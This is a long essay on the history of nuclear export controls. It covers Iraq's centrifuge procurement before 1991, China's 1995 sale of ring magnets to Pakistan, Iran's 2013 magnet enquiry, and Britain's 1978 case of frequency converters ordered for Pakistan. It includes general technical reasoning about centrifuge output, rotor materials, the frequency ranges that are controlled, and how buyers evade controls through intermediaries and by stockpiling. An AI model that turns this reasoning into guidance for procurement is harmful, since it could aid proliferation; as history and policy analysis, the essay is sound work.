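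German engineers brought better designs to Baghdad in August 1988. At least two of the experts who helped Iraq came from MAN Technologie, a German firm that worked with Urenco. By the end of the year Iraq had detailed drawings of many parts and a guide to the main suppliers, but no working prototype. Iraqi officials debated whether to order a whole factory before they had tested one. Ordering early could waste money on the wrong machines if the design changed, but waiting would give Western intelligence agencies more time to discover the programme and obstruct its purchases. The officials chose to buy the factory equipment and raw materials straight away.

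The factory, Al Furat, was to make 1,000 centrifuges a year at first and 4,000 later. The planners set output high partly because they expected to reject many parts. They estimated that 1,500 working machines would produce about 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for one bomb. That implies a little over 2 SWU a year per machine on Krass's figures, which was modest for the time.

Iraq signed most of the important contracts between late 1988 and mid-1989. Because it planned to use maraging steel rotors, it ordered flow-forming equipment, heat-treatment furnaces, special welding equipment and precise computer-controlled machine tools. In 1987 it had bought a share in one of its suppliers, H+H Metalform, a German maker of flow-forming machines, according to exportcontrols.info's *H+H Metalform*. Exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* reports that H+H signed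 a contract worth 6.3 million Deutschmarks in December 1988 for a flow-forming machine and associated equipment, and delivered the order at the end of 1989. By 1991 the firm had sold Iraq nine flow-forming machines, by ISG's count.

Iraq hired the German firm Interatom and the British firm ITSC for the clean rooms that centrifuge work needs, in contracts worth about 25 million Deutschmarks and £10 million. It told Interatom that its building was a workshop for making tubes, but the building was meant for final assembly and a test cascade. Iraq raised the cascade's planned size from 36 centrifuges to 120 during the design work.

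Iraq also wanted ready-made parts for 50 prototypes, and sent drawings of individual components to several European firms. *Preventing Illegal Exports*, from exportcontrols.info, names the German companies C. Plath and RO-SCH among them. At the same time, Iraq was buying raw materials and parts for a few thousand more machines. The Iraqis knew that some of this stock might become obsolete, but they were more worried about being unable to get it later.

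United Nations inspectors pieced together many of these purchases after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq at first declared only 3.25 tonnes of maraging steel, but by the tenth IAEA inspection it had admitted to buying 100 tonnes. In December 1991 the agency published the names of firms that had made equipment and materials for the centrifuge work. The Los Angeles Times (1991) listed H+H for a flow-forming machine and the American chemical company Du Pont for vacuum pump oil. A manufacturer's name on the equipment does not show that the manufacturer knew where it would end up, and vacuum pump oil has many ordinary buyers.

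### One centrifuge on a test stand

Despite all this equipment, Iraq failed to develop a maraging steel rotor because its engineers could not manufacture it well enough, according to ISG. H+H had agreed to supply about 50 as a stopgap, but it also had problems making them. Iraq therefore pursued carbon fibre rotors alongside the steel ones from the late spring of 1989. Bruno Stemmler, one of the German experts, seems to have persuaded the Iraqis to try this, and he brought in a colleague, Karl-Heinz Schaab, according to exportcontrols.info.

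Schaab supplied a design and some finished sample rotors. By mid-1990 Iraq had built two centrifuges with imported carbon fibre rotors and tested one of them with uranium hexafluoride. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* puts the output at 1.9 SWU a year, close to what the plans for 1,500 machines required of each. Iraq could not make suitable carbon fibre itself, and it tried to buy a winding machine from a Swiss company and the fibre through a German one.

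After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make a single bomb. It planned to take enriched fuel from its safeguarded research reactors and enrich it further in a cascade of 50 centrifuges. When the war ended the programme in early 1991, Iraq had one centrifuge running on a test stand and was still building the facilities for a small cascade.

Export controls did little to stop Iraq from making steel rotors. The flow-forming machines and the steel had already arrived, but Iraq lacked the skill to make rotors with them and ran out of time to acquire it. It might have succeeded with a few more years and continued German help. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Iraq planned to have 500 centrifuges running by 1996.

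Iraq's purchases in Europe led intelligence analysts to suspect centrifuge work before the war, but the orders did not reveal where Iraq meant to put the centrifuges. The analysts did not know the programme's full extent, and the coalition neither found nor bombed Rashdiya and Al Furat in 1991. The IAEA, which had been inspecting Iraq's declared sites throughout, knew even less. An IAEA account of the first inspections after the war describes years of press speculation but no hard information.

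Iraq's purchases of unlisted machines and materials prompted the dual-use list of 1992. The suppliers were also acting on a recommendation from the NPT's 1990 review conference that states coordinate their controls on goods outside Article III.2, according to the group's guide, which the IAEA published. The present list covers the main things Iraq sought for its rotors, including maraging steel, carbon fibre, and flow-forming and winding machines. Rotors made for centrifuges, like the finished ones Schaab supplied, are on the trigger list instead, so that case was a failure of enforcement that a longer list could not have fixed.

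### Falling back on a weaker machine

A material makes a good chokepoint if few suppliers can provide it and a programme cannot easily replace it. Fairly few suppliers can provide maraging steel or high-grade carbon fibre, because making either one takes specialised industry. But a state that cannot get them can build its rotors from aluminium and accept a lower output.

Iran's first production model, the IR-1, has aluminium rotor tubes joined by maraging steel bellows and produces about 0.8 SWU a year, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* (2021). The later IR-2m, which uses carbon fibre and maraging steel, produces about 4 to 5 SWU a year, based on figures in Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*. A plant producing 5,000 SWU a year, enough for roughly one bomb, would need about 6,250 IR-1s or 1,000 to 1,250 IR-2ms.

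A builder using the weaker machine has to make, balance and connect five or six times as many centrifuges, each of which can break. It also needs several times as many motors and bearings, and buying them gives foreign governments more orders to notice. But the larger plant is still not conspicuous. If the machines stood as close together as in Habib's example, 6,250 of them would fill about 3,000 square metres, the size of a modest warehouse. Iran accepted these drawbacks and installed more than 7,000 IR-1s.

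Even the IR-1, which has aluminium rotor tubes, needs maraging steel for the bellows that join them. Bellows are a better chokepoint than the maraging steel tubes of more advanced rotors, because a builder can use aluminium tubes instead. A builder can avoid bellows only by using a single short tube, and early machines of that kind produced 1 SWU a year or less. Controls on bellows can therefore limit a programme to short, low-output machines for a time, but they cannot rule out a bomb if the builder is willing to make enough of those machines.

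Export controls on aluminium are a weak barrier to building centrifuges, and attempts to buy it are weak evidence of a centrifuge programme. One Iraqi state factory had 500 tons of high-strength aluminium alloy as 120 mm shafts, and before the 2003 war Iraq was using such material for rockets. This overlap also led to the dispute over whether the aluminium tubes Iraq tried to buy from 2001 were for centrifuges or rockets.

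Iraq switched from steel to carbon fibre, a more advanced material that it was further from being able to produce. Its first successful rotors were carbon fibre because Schaab could supply them ready-made. Access to one willing expert can therefore matter more to a small programme than how hard a material is to make. It matters less to a programme that needs thousands of machines, since no individual can supply that many rotors from a workshop.

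The machines that make rotors need stricter control than the materials because one machine can make rotors for years after its supplier stops selling to the buyer. Each rotor uses up some steel, so cutting off the supply of steel eventually stops production. A flow-forming machine can also do civilian or conventional military work in the meantime. When UN inspectors found eight of the H+H machines at an Iraqi factory in 1993, officials there said they had used them to make rockets. A buyer can get some of the same security with materials by stockpiling them. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* records that in 1995, four years after the inspections began, Iraq handed over 17 tonnes of maraging steel and enough carbon fibre for more than 1,000 centrifuges.

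## Ring magnets and China's 1995 sale to Pakistan

A centrifuge rotor needs bearings that hold it upright at full speed, but an ordinary bearing at the top would rub, heat up and wear. Many designs descended from Gernot Zippe's instead stand the rotor on a small pivot and steady its upper end with a ring magnet that never touches it. These magnets are among the cheaper parts of the machine. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state firm sold Pakistan about 5,000 of them, and the United States spent three months deciding whether the sale had broken any rule and whether China's government was responsible.

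### A part with ordinary relatives

The trigger list describes the whole bearing rather than the magnet alone. In the 1994 text, a ring-shaped magnet hangs in a housing that contains a damping medium to absorb vibration. The magnet couples with a second magnet, or with a piece of magnetic metal, on the rotor's top cap. The entry gives figures for shape and strength only as properties the magnet "may" have, but it requires either that the magnetic axis lie very close to the geometric axis or that the buyer has asked for unusually uniform material.

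Precision matters because ring magnets are common. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions* noted in 1996 that car windscreen wipers and stereo equipment contain them. A loudspeaker tolerates a slightly uneven magnet much better than a centrifuge does. A customs officer who sees only "ring magnets" on an invoice can't tell how precisely they were made, and would have no reason to ask because of the price. The dual-use list has no entry for ring magnets, so one that doesn't meet the trigger list's specification needs a licence only if somebody suspects the buyer.

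Pakistan had already tried to buy such magnets in Germany in 1991. *Ring Magnets* (Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis, 2013) describes the attempt, drawing on an account by the journalist Mark Hibbs. Pakistan first said the magnets were for a company called Telephone Industries, which was believable because field telephones also contain magnets. It later asked for an exact size and very fine tolerances. The purchase failed, and within about three years Pakistan had found a supplier in China.

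### The sale to Kahuta

The magnets went to the Khan Research Laboratories at Kahuta, which ran Pakistan's centrifuge plant outside IAEA safeguards. The US Congressional Research Service's 1996 briefing *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes three shipments between December 1994 and mid-1995. The deal was worth about $70,000, or $14 a magnet.

American intelligence seems to have got firm evidence only after the last shipment had arrived. Bill Gertz, the reporter who broke the story, later wrote in an account published by the Hoover Institution that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, reported the deal in December 1995. The next month, the State Department quietly approached the China National Nuclear Corporation, which replied that it had no information. Gertz's article appeared in the Washington Times on 5 February 1996. Two days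 later, the Washington Post quoted officials who had seen the intelligence and said there was no doubt about it. In *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan*, Larry Pressler (1996), a senator who wanted sanctions on China and Pakistan, had both articles printed in the Congressional Record.

In his first article, Gertz reported that officials had not named the seller, but he quoted a congressional source who thought the China National Nuclear Corporation had probably made the magnets. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2006) identifies the seller as the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, a subsidiary of that company. The State Department never publicly named the seller. In January 1997 it confirmed only that "a Chinese entity" had transferred a large number of ring magnets for Pakistan's enrichment programme.

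Nobody seems to have published an official estimate of how many centrifuges the order would have equipped. Physics Today's *Iran attempted large-scale purchase of banned centrifuge magnets* (2013) equates 100,000 magnets with up to 50,000 machines, or two magnets each. At that rate, 5,000 magnets would equip roughly 2,500 centrifuges. If Pakistan's machines each needed only one purchased magnet, with a piece of plain magnetic metal opposite it, the order would have equipped 5,000.

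At Habib's figure of 5 SWU a year per P-2, 2,500 machines would do 12,500 SWU a year, enough for two or three bombs. That is within the range that Western intelligence agencies credited Pakistan with before 1992, so the order could have been for either a large expansion or a complete set of replacements for machines Pakistan already had. One trade-press report, cited by the Congressional Research Service, described the magnets as a "future reserve supply" for Kahuta.

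### Whether the sale broke the treaty

China had joined the NPT in 1992 as one of its five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Article I forbids those states from helping any non-nuclear-weapon state make nuclear weapons. The safeguards condition in Article III.2 also covers exports to states outside the treaty, such as Pakistan. Both articles bound China in 1994, but the suppliers' lists did not, because China belonged to neither the Zangger Committee nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

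Chinese negotiators argued that ring magnets were not on the trigger list. The United States largely conceded this, and in the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1996), the president's spokesman agreed that the magnets were "not specifically" listed. According to the Los Angeles Times, American officials appealed instead to the spirit of the treaty, which in their view ruled out anything that would help a non-nuclear state develop nuclear weapons.

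They may have conceded too much. China's was a fair reading of the list's wording, since the list names a bearing assembly and a loose magnet is only part of one. But the list only gives examples of what the treaty covers. Robert Einhorn, the State Department official who handled the case, called the magnets "custom-built" in Senate testimony the following year, published in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Proliferation* (1997). A magnet made to fit a particular centrifuge seems a good example of something specially designed for enrichment. At the same hearing, Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, argued on these grounds that the sale had violated both articles. He added that, as far as he knew, the State Department had never said otherwise.

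### Who in Beijing knew

American sanctions law did not depend on settling that question. Its most important provision, in the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act of 1994, barred the Export-Import Bank from backing American exports to any country whose government had "willfully" aided a non-nuclear-weapon state's unsafeguarded enrichment work. The Washington Post put the business at stake in China at nearly $10 billion, more than 140,000 times the price of the magnets. Boeing and Westinghouse told the White House that sanctions would hurt them.

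The administration was divided. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, CIA Director John Deutch said at a White House meeting that Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale. Defense Secretary William Perry supported him. Officials from the Commerce and Treasury Departments and the trade representative's office answered that there was no solid proof. At the end of February, Secretary of State Warren Christopher asked the Export-Import Bank to suspend new financing for a month while he sought more information.

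On 10 May Christopher concluded that there were insufficient grounds for sanctions. He accepted that a Chinese state-owned company had sold the magnets, but found no evidence that senior officials in Beijing had known about the sale. China's account had changed by then. In February one official had called the matter peaceful nuclear cooperation, without denying the sale, and another had denied that China ever transferred equipment for making nuclear weapons. In May senior Chinese officials told the Americans that the government had been unaware of any transfer.

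Einhorn defended the finding by explaining how China's export system worked. He told the senators that Chinese officials treated ring magnets as general commercial goods, and that a deal worth less than $70,000 could easily have gone through without anyone senior seeing it. Later testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission described the sale as the best example of a grey area in which high-level approval might not be needed. China also told the Americans that it had removed the official responsible from his post. Einhorn thought the reason was embarrassment at the publicity.

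Einhorn's prepared statement said that exports of specialised nuclear equipment did appear to go through central approval in China, while exports of dual-use goods often did not. Beijing's defence that it did not know is therefore plausible if the magnets passed as ordinary goods, but much less so if Chinese officials recognised them as centrifuge parts. The same statement called the magnets custom-built, which makes the defence harder to accept. The magnets could still have passed as ordinary goods if the factory knew what it was making and the paperwork did not show it, but then somebody in a state-owned nuclear company knew what they were.

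Milhollin thought that was enough, because governments can act only through their employees and at least mid-level officials had known about the sale. The company's parent was also under the direct control of the State Council, China's cabinet. Little of this contradicts Christopher's factual finding, since Deutch too had spoken only of officials "at some level". The dispute was over how senior the officials who know of a sale must be before the country is legally responsible for it.

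The evidence was also weaker than the word "cleared" suggests. Senator Carl Levin asked Einhorn whether the administration had found that the sale was not wilful, or had merely been unable to find that it was. Einhorn corrected his earlier answer and said it was the latter. Milhollin described a separate provision that barred any firm from selling to the American government if it knowingly and materially helped a country like Pakistan obtain enriched uranium. This provision depended on what the firm knew, so ignorance in Beijing does not explain why the administration did not apply it to the seller. The penalty would have been light, however, for a company whose business was in China and Pakistan.

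### The pledge of 11 May

To avoid sanctions, China made a one-sentence public commitment on 11 May 1996: "China will not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities." American officials said China had also privately confirmed that this ruled out further sales of ring magnets to such facilities. The public statement did not mention magnets, and according to the Congressional Research Service, China had refused repeated requests for a broader pledge. China had already been saying since 1984 that it required safeguards on its nuclear exports.

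The promise had one practical advantage over a list. Because it applied to the destination, there would be no need to argue again over whether a magnet was a trigger-list item if the customer was Kahuta. For the same reason, it did nothing about a state like Iran, whose declared plants were under safeguards and which American officials suspected of running a secret weapons programme.

Members of both American parties attacked the outcome. Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House National Security Committee, accused the administration of ignoring Chinese violations of international law. Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat, objected that the Export-Import Bank could now lend taxpayers' money to support business with the company behind the sale. In 1995, while the magnets were being shipped, the administration had lobbied Congress to release more than $370 million of military equipment to Pakistan.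 Pressler doubted that Congress would have agreed had it known about the sale.

James Lilley, a former ambassador to China, wanted a tougher policy but thought this was the wrong penalty. He told the Senate that withdrawing billions in trade finance over magnets worth a few tens of thousands of dollars was far out of proportion, and that China knew American business would not accept it. He thought earlier sanctions had worked better because they withheld satellites and supercomputers that China particularly wanted. Einhorn agreed that the laws did not always match penalties to offences. Congress seems to have drawn a similar lesson, because in September 1996 it added language on "persons" to the Export-Import Bank Act, which until then had directed this penalty at countries.

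Einhorn also argued that a threat can achieve more than the penalty, because a government that has already been penalized has less reason to make concessions. He credited the suspended loans with helping to produce the pledge. Milhollin also believed that China responded to pressure, but he thought a threat would lose its force if Washington never carried it out. The magnet case supports Einhorn on the immediate result. It is harder to say whether the case weakened later threats, since the United States had already imposed missile sanctions on China twice and lifted them early both times.

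The pledge probably did little to hinder Pakistan. According to the Los Angeles Times, American officials tacitly admitted that Pakistan could make the magnets itself and would almost certainly do so once Chinese supplies stopped. Pakistan's foreign secretary had said in February 1992 that the country already had the components and know-how for at least one nuclear device, so the magnets did not give it the bomb, though they may have saved it some time and trouble in running its centrifuges. Gertz, however, calls the sale a major boost to Pakistan's nuclear programme and points to its nuclear test of May 1998.

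### New rules and further sales

China changed its export rules over the next two years. In September 1997 Premier Li Peng issued the country's first nationwide regulations on nuclear exports, and in October China joined the Zangger Committee. Regulations on dual-use nuclear goods followed in June 1998. In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), China then amended both sets of regulations to require full-scope safeguards and to include a catch-all control.

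The magnet dispute was only one reason China tightened its export controls. China also wanted American nuclear technology, but its 1985 cooperation agreement with the United States had never taken effect because the president first had to certify, in effect, that China was not helping other states get the bomb. Einhorn told the Senate in April 1997 that he hoped this certification would soon be possible. China issued its first regulations and joined the Zangger Committee in the weeks before President Jiang Zemin met President Clinton in Washington that October. Still, the American talks over the magnets had exposed China's lack of controls on dual-use goods, and the new rules covered those goods directly.

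Reports of further sales began within months of the pledge. In October 1996 the Washington Times described a CIA report that the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, which had sold the magnets, had also sold a special industrial furnace and diagnostic equipment to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities in Pakistan. According to Kan, the CIA expected the equipment to arrive in early September and thought senior officials had probably approved the deal. The CIA also reported that Chinese officials planned to submit false papers about the destination. If so, ignorance could no longer explain the sales. The State Department replied that it had not concluded that China had broken its promise, and did not say publicly whether the transfer had taken place before 11 May.

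The official assessments are hard to reconcile. The director of central intelligence reported that China was the "principal supplier" to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the second half of 1996. Yet in a statement of late 1997, reproduced in the Wisconsin Project's *China*, the United States found no basis to conclude that China had acted inconsistently with the pledge. Both assessments might be correct if the goods had left China before May 1996 or went to buyers that were not themselves nuclear facilities. In 2003, intelligence officials still could not rule out contacts between Chinese firms and Pakistan's weapons programme.

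Over a longer period, the conduct of China's state firms improved. In testimony to the China commission, the Wisconsin Project judged that they no longer exported equipment for making bomb material without requiring safeguards. It was much less satisfied with China's record as a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China has kept building power reactors in Pakistan, which does not accept full-scope safeguards, and has justified some of them under an agreement that predates its membership. Each reactor is under safeguards, but the Wisconsin Project objects that the reactors free Pakistan to use more of its other nuclear plants for weapons.

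Much of the troublesome trade shifted to private Chinese companies and individuals, who sell dual-use goods that often fall just below the control limits. Joining a supplier group does little to stop these sales unless the government enforces its catch-all rule. The Wisconsin Project described Beijing's attitude as passive at best.

### Iran and the 100,000 magnets

A dispute in 2013 concerned this newer kind of trade. That February, David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security published evidence that an Iranian trading company had sought 100,000 ring magnets from China in late 2011. Warrick (2013) reported in the Washington Post article *Iran's Bid to Buy Banned Magnets Stokes Fears about Major Expansion* that the magnets' dimensions appeared to match those in Iran's IR-1 centrifuge. The order would have been enough for more than five times as many centrifuges as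 Iran had. Nobody knew whether Iran had obtained any of the magnets.

The physicist Yousaf Butt objected that the evidence was very thin. In LobeLog's *Q&A on the Iranian Nuclear Crisis with Yousaf Butt*, he rejected the newspaper's description of the magnets as highly specialised, pointing out that similar ones are used in loudspeakers, electric motors and car radiator fans. He also stressed that Albright had produced only an alleged enquiry on a website. An enquiry is easy to post and does not show that anyone placed an order, let alone that goods moved. In *What is the Quality of Scientific Evidence Against Iran*, Butt (2014) called the story inaccurate as well as exaggerated.

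The magnets in the enquiry were well below the strength specified in the trigger list, which made some commentators doubt that they were for centrifuges. Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis compared them with the magnets Pakistan had tried to buy in Germany in 1991 and concluded that their strength was consistent with an early machine like the IR-1. They noted that the list's figures are negotiated compromises, and so a poor guide to what an old design needs. Because the magnets were below the listed strength, any ban on them would have had to be based on their intended use.

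If magnets of that strength had been useless in an IR-1, this comparison would have disproved the allegation against Iran. They were suitable, but that did not prove the allegation, because the enquiry was still consistent with both centrifuges and loudspeakers, as Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis acknowledged. The exact dimensions and tolerances would have been much more informative. Albright had withheld them for fear of helping other centrifuge programmes, so outsiders could not check his conclusion that the magnets would fit with minor changes to the bearing.

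The size of the request is also ambiguous. It could point to a very ambitious expansion, but 100,000 is an ordinary number for a manufacturer of small motors. The best evidence against the innocent explanation was probably that Canada had sanctioned the company in 2012 for supporting sensitive nuclear work in Iran, though it did not publish the details.

American officials could be far more confident about the 1995 sale because they knew the magnets had gone to Kahuta, where the only plausible use was in centrifuges. But they already knew about the plant there, so the purchase did not lead them to a hidden one. If an unknown trading company had received the same 5,000 magnets, officials would have learned much less from the sale.

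## Frequency converters and the British order of 1978

A frequency converter raises the frequency of mains current so that a centrifuge motor can run fast enough to separate uranium. Mains current alternates 50 or 60 times a second, and the rotor of the simplest alternating-current motor turns once per cycle, which is far too slow. The frequency of the converter's output sets the motor's speed. The device is called an inverter in British papers of the 1970s and a frequency changer in the control lists. In 1978 the British government discovered that a firm in Swindon was making a batch of these converters for Pakistan and that the government had no legal power to stop the sale.

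### Why the frequency must be high and steady

A rotor 100 mm across that turns 1,000 times a second has a wall speed of about 314 metres per second. To drive it at that speed with the simplest motor, the supply has to alternate about 1,000 times a second, or at 1,000 hertz (Hz). On a 50 Hz mains supply, the same rotor would reach less than 16 metres per second.

The frequency also has to stay steady. Running 10 per cent too fast adds 21 per cent to the stress in the rotor wall. Running too slowly reduces output and may bring a long rotor close to one of the speeds at which it bends. The centrifuges in a cascade must also run at the speed the cascade's designers assumed, or the flows between stages no longer match. Saboteurs, including the makers of the Stuxnet computer worm, later exploited this dependence on the power supply.

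Like centrifuges, high-speed cutting tools and some medical equipment need fast, well-controlled motors. A buyer can therefore give an innocent reason for ordering a frequency converter. In 1978, Pakistan's agents said that theirs were for a textile mill.

### Orders through intermediaries

British and Dutch officials knew of Pakistan's interest three years before the 1978 order. On the margins of a Urenco security meeting in October 1975, Dutch officials mentioned a Pakistani approach to Emerson Electric Industrial Controls, according to *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), a summary of a letter in the British archives. Emerson, based in Swindon, was the British arm of an American company.

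In 1976 the British government learned that Pakistan wanted to buy converters from Emerson for the Rawalpindi Ordnance Factory. Officials suspected that the converters were for a centrifuge plant but found no legal way to stop the export, so they did nothing. They admitted this to the Americans two years later, in a paper attached to a memorandum by Locke (1978), in *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*. Emerson had sent small shipments to Rawalpindi in 1977.

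The fullest account of what followed is *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia* (Craig, 2014), a thesis based on British and American archives. In March 1978 Emerson's managing director, E. S. Harris, told the Department of Energy about a new £2 million enquiry from Weargate, a supply agent in Swansea acting for the Pakistani government. Harris said the specification resembled that of the converters at Capenhurst, the British centrifuge plant in Cheshire. The government was therefore relying on a supplier who recognised the specification and was willing to report a valuable customer. It asked several bodies for technical opinions, including British Nuclear Fuels, which ran Capenhurst, and they agreed that the converters were probably for an enrichment plant.

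Kit Burdess, a diplomat at the British embassy in Islamabad, knew the textile factory that Pakistan had named. He reported that it could not spin cloth and made its goods from material produced elsewhere in the country. Even so, he advised against blocking the order at that stage. A refusal could alert the Pakistanis and make them more secretive, and he thought confronting them would work only if Britain had incontrovertible proof.

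American officials were harder to convince. Locke, who worked on non-proliferation at the State Department, agreed that converters might fall within the spirit of the trigger list if the British were right about their use, but said the United States had no information about Pakistani centrifuge work. In April Joseph Nye, a senior colleague, questioned the quality of the British evidence. The Carter administration was concentrating on a plant that France had agreed to build in Pakistan to extract plutonium, the other material used in nuclear weapons, from spent reactor fuel. That plant was large and publicly known, while the evidence for a centrifuge plant consisted mainly of orders for ordinary-looking equipment.

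### From Allaun's questions to the November control

Frank Allaun, a Labour MP and veteran campaigner against nuclear weapons, made the matter public on 21 July 1978, when he asked in Parliament about converters that the German company TEAM had bought for supply to Pakistan. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, replied that equipment specially designed for centrifuge installations had not been under control "at that time" but now was (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W*, 1978). Five days later Allaun named Emerson and asked whether the trade secretary, Edmund Dell, had approved its sales. Dell said no, and added that the firm would have needed a licence only if the goods had been on the control list.

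Benn's answer was accurate but could easily mislead, because the new control covered only equipment specially designed for centrifuges. A converter with many industrial uses could still leave the country without a licence. Craig shows that officials had been working on the problem since March, although they had not yet stopped anything. Several histories instead treat Allaun's later questions as the moment the government began to take it seriously. By late summer Emerson had won the contract and was making the units.

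The Department of Trade did not want to burden exporters further. The Foreign Office considered asking Pakistan for an assurance about how it would use the converters, but David Hannay, who headed its energy department, thought Pakistan would simply deny that they were for a bomb. Britain would then have to allow the export or call the Pakistanis liars. On 30 August Benn urged the foreign secretary, David Owen, to do everything possible to prevent the spread of sensitive technology. Owen agreed in September and accepted that some British firms would lose orders.

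The small sums at stake made it easier to restrict converter exports. Craig points out that Owen was willing to give up a few million pounds of converter sales but defended a sale of Jaguar strike aircraft to India worth about £1 billion. American officials had warned that the Jaguars would increase Pakistan's fear of India, its main reason for wanting a bomb.

Newspapers reported the story on 6 October. Emerson had a £1.25 million contract for 12 large converters and had refused to abandon it, according to a press report in the Foreign Office files summarised in *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023). The company's personnel manager, Alasdair Malpas, told the Guardian that the contract was with an agent, who might sue for damages, and that Pakistan could easily buy the equipment elsewhere. "There is nothing magic about it," he said. A legal ban would presumably have protected Emerson better than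 a voluntary withdrawal, because the company could have blamed the government.

These converters cost more than £100,000 each, so each must have been meant to drive many centrifuges at once. An order for converters is therefore a poorer guide to a plant's size than an order for rotors or bellows, unless an analyst also knows the converters' power.

Ministers decided to require a licence for converters and then refuse it. According to *Pages 59-62 from FCO 372113* (2023), they planned to tell Pakistan that Britain had introduced a general control because the equipment could be used in a centrifuge plant, and not to mention their suspicions about this order. The control took effect on 9 November 1978 and covered converters with a multi-phase output of 600 to 2,000 Hz, whatever the destination. For a rotor 100 mm across and the simplest motor, that range corresponds to wall speeds from about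 190 to 630 metres per second. This left a good margin at the top, because a maraging steel rotor would fail well below the upper figure.

A few months later the government extended the control to parts and sub-assemblies of these converters, as a minister explained in Hansard's *HC Deb 02 July 1979 vol 969 c431W* (1979).

### What had already left

Official statements conflict on what equipment Emerson shipped from the port of Tilbury to Pakistan in August 1978, while ministers were still debating the ban. Emerson told officials that the equipment had nothing to do with the Weargate contract, according to *Page 38 from FCO 37/2114* (2023). An official reply summarised in *Page 9 from FCO 372113* (2023) described it as a common power supply system for industrial and commercial use.

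In July 1979, Allaun asked why he had been told that the August shipment was irrelevant to Pakistan's weapons programme when it had since proved relevant. Cecil Parkinson, a trade minister in the new Conservative government, replied that he could not "account for a decision made by a member of the previous Administration", according to Hansard's *HC Deb 09 July 1979 vol 970 c39W* (1979). He did not say whether the shipment had been relevant.

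On the same day Lord Trefgarne, speaking for the government in the House of Lords, was more forthcoming. He first said that goods with general industrial uses could have gone to Pakistan without a licence. When pressed, he said the government knew of components supplied "last year" that might have been used for enrichment, and admitted, "We did supply some frequency changers" (Hansard, *HL Deb 09 July 1979 vol 401 cc645-7*, 1979).

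Two days later, Allaun said in a question printed in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979) that a third of the order had reached Pakistan before the ban and that the rest was finished and still in the factory. He asked the government to make sure that no intermediary exported it. Parkinson answered only that anyone exporting such goods would need a licence and that officials enforced the control at the ports.

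Trefgarne's words partly support Allaun. "Last year" meant 1978, so he may not have meant the shipments of 1977. But he did not mention Tilbury or say the components came from the Weargate order, and he may have been careless about the date. No minister confirmed that a third of the order had gone. The National Security Archive (2011), drawing on later histories, also concludes that the British acted too late to stop a shipment.

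The government could not easily settle the question because Emerson had needed no licence before 9 November, which left officials with no applications to check. They seem to have relied largely on the company's account of what it had sent. If Allaun was right, Britain lost much of the benefit of hearing about the order early because eight months passed between Harris's warning and the ban.

### Asking other suppliers to refuse

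According to *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023), British officials wanted other governments to refuse too, so that Pakistan could not place the order elsewhere and Emerson would not lose it to a competitor. The British paper of March 1978 had already mentioned an American and a West German firm competing for the contract.

The Department of Industry sorted the possible suppliers into three groups. It knew that some countries, such as France, West Germany and Switzerland, could make converters. Others, including Japan and Sweden, had the technology, but the department was not sure that anyone there used it to make converters. It assumed that a third group, including India, Iran and the Soviet Union, could make something comparable if they wished. The number of possible suppliers is an argument against treating converters as a chokepoint.

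On 26 October 1978 Owen sent embassies in the supplier countries the British demarche, which asked governments to adopt controls like Britain's. He wanted his diplomats to avoid giving the impression of a crusade against Pakistan. Britain did not approach the Soviet Union, because officials doubted that its commitment to non-proliferation would outweigh its political interests in Pakistan. The Americans, who were planning their own demarche on the plutonium plant, did not yet want to approach states close to having nuclear weapons. Some of these states might refuse to help or tell Pakistan, according to the Wilson Center's *Pakistan Proliferation Problem* (1978).

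In their replies, Australia, Canada, Italy, Spain and Sweden broadly agreed with Britain, while the Dutch thought they might have trouble finding out about orders. Japan said it could not control converter exports for the time being, according to *Pages 13-15 from FCO 37 /2114* (2023). West Germany replied that its existing controls covered converters. A West German diplomat gave the Americans a similar assurance about his country's export controls in general. The National Security Archive calls this confidence misplaced, because Pakistan had already bought a good deal of dual-use technology in West Germany.

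Britain also wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to list "grey area" goods of this kind. When the group first drew up its trigger list, it knew that a nuclear plant could use many standard industrial items, but it left them off because they had so many other uses. It did not adopt a dual-use list until 1992.

### "Delay" as the best outcome

The officials who designed the ban did not expect it to stop Pakistan. The most detailed statement of their doubts, summarised in *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113*, notes that Pakistan already had similar converters from an earlier contract, engineers trained to use and repair them, and comprehensive design information. It could probably build more itself or have an ordinary electronics manufacturer make them. The paper adds that electrical firms all over the world made rotating generators that could supply high-frequency power.

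The same paper lists what Emerson would lose from cancellation, including jobs and profits, so some of it may reflect the company's interest in arguing that a ban would be pointless. But the Foreign Office had no such interest, and according to *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023), it also accepted that Pakistan had the necessary technology and that delay might be the best available result.

*Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises a letter that questioned whether even a delay was worth the effort. Because converters had so many industrial uses, officials would have to investigate many harmless orders and would need reliable information about each customer. They might force British firms to break contracts without achieving anything.

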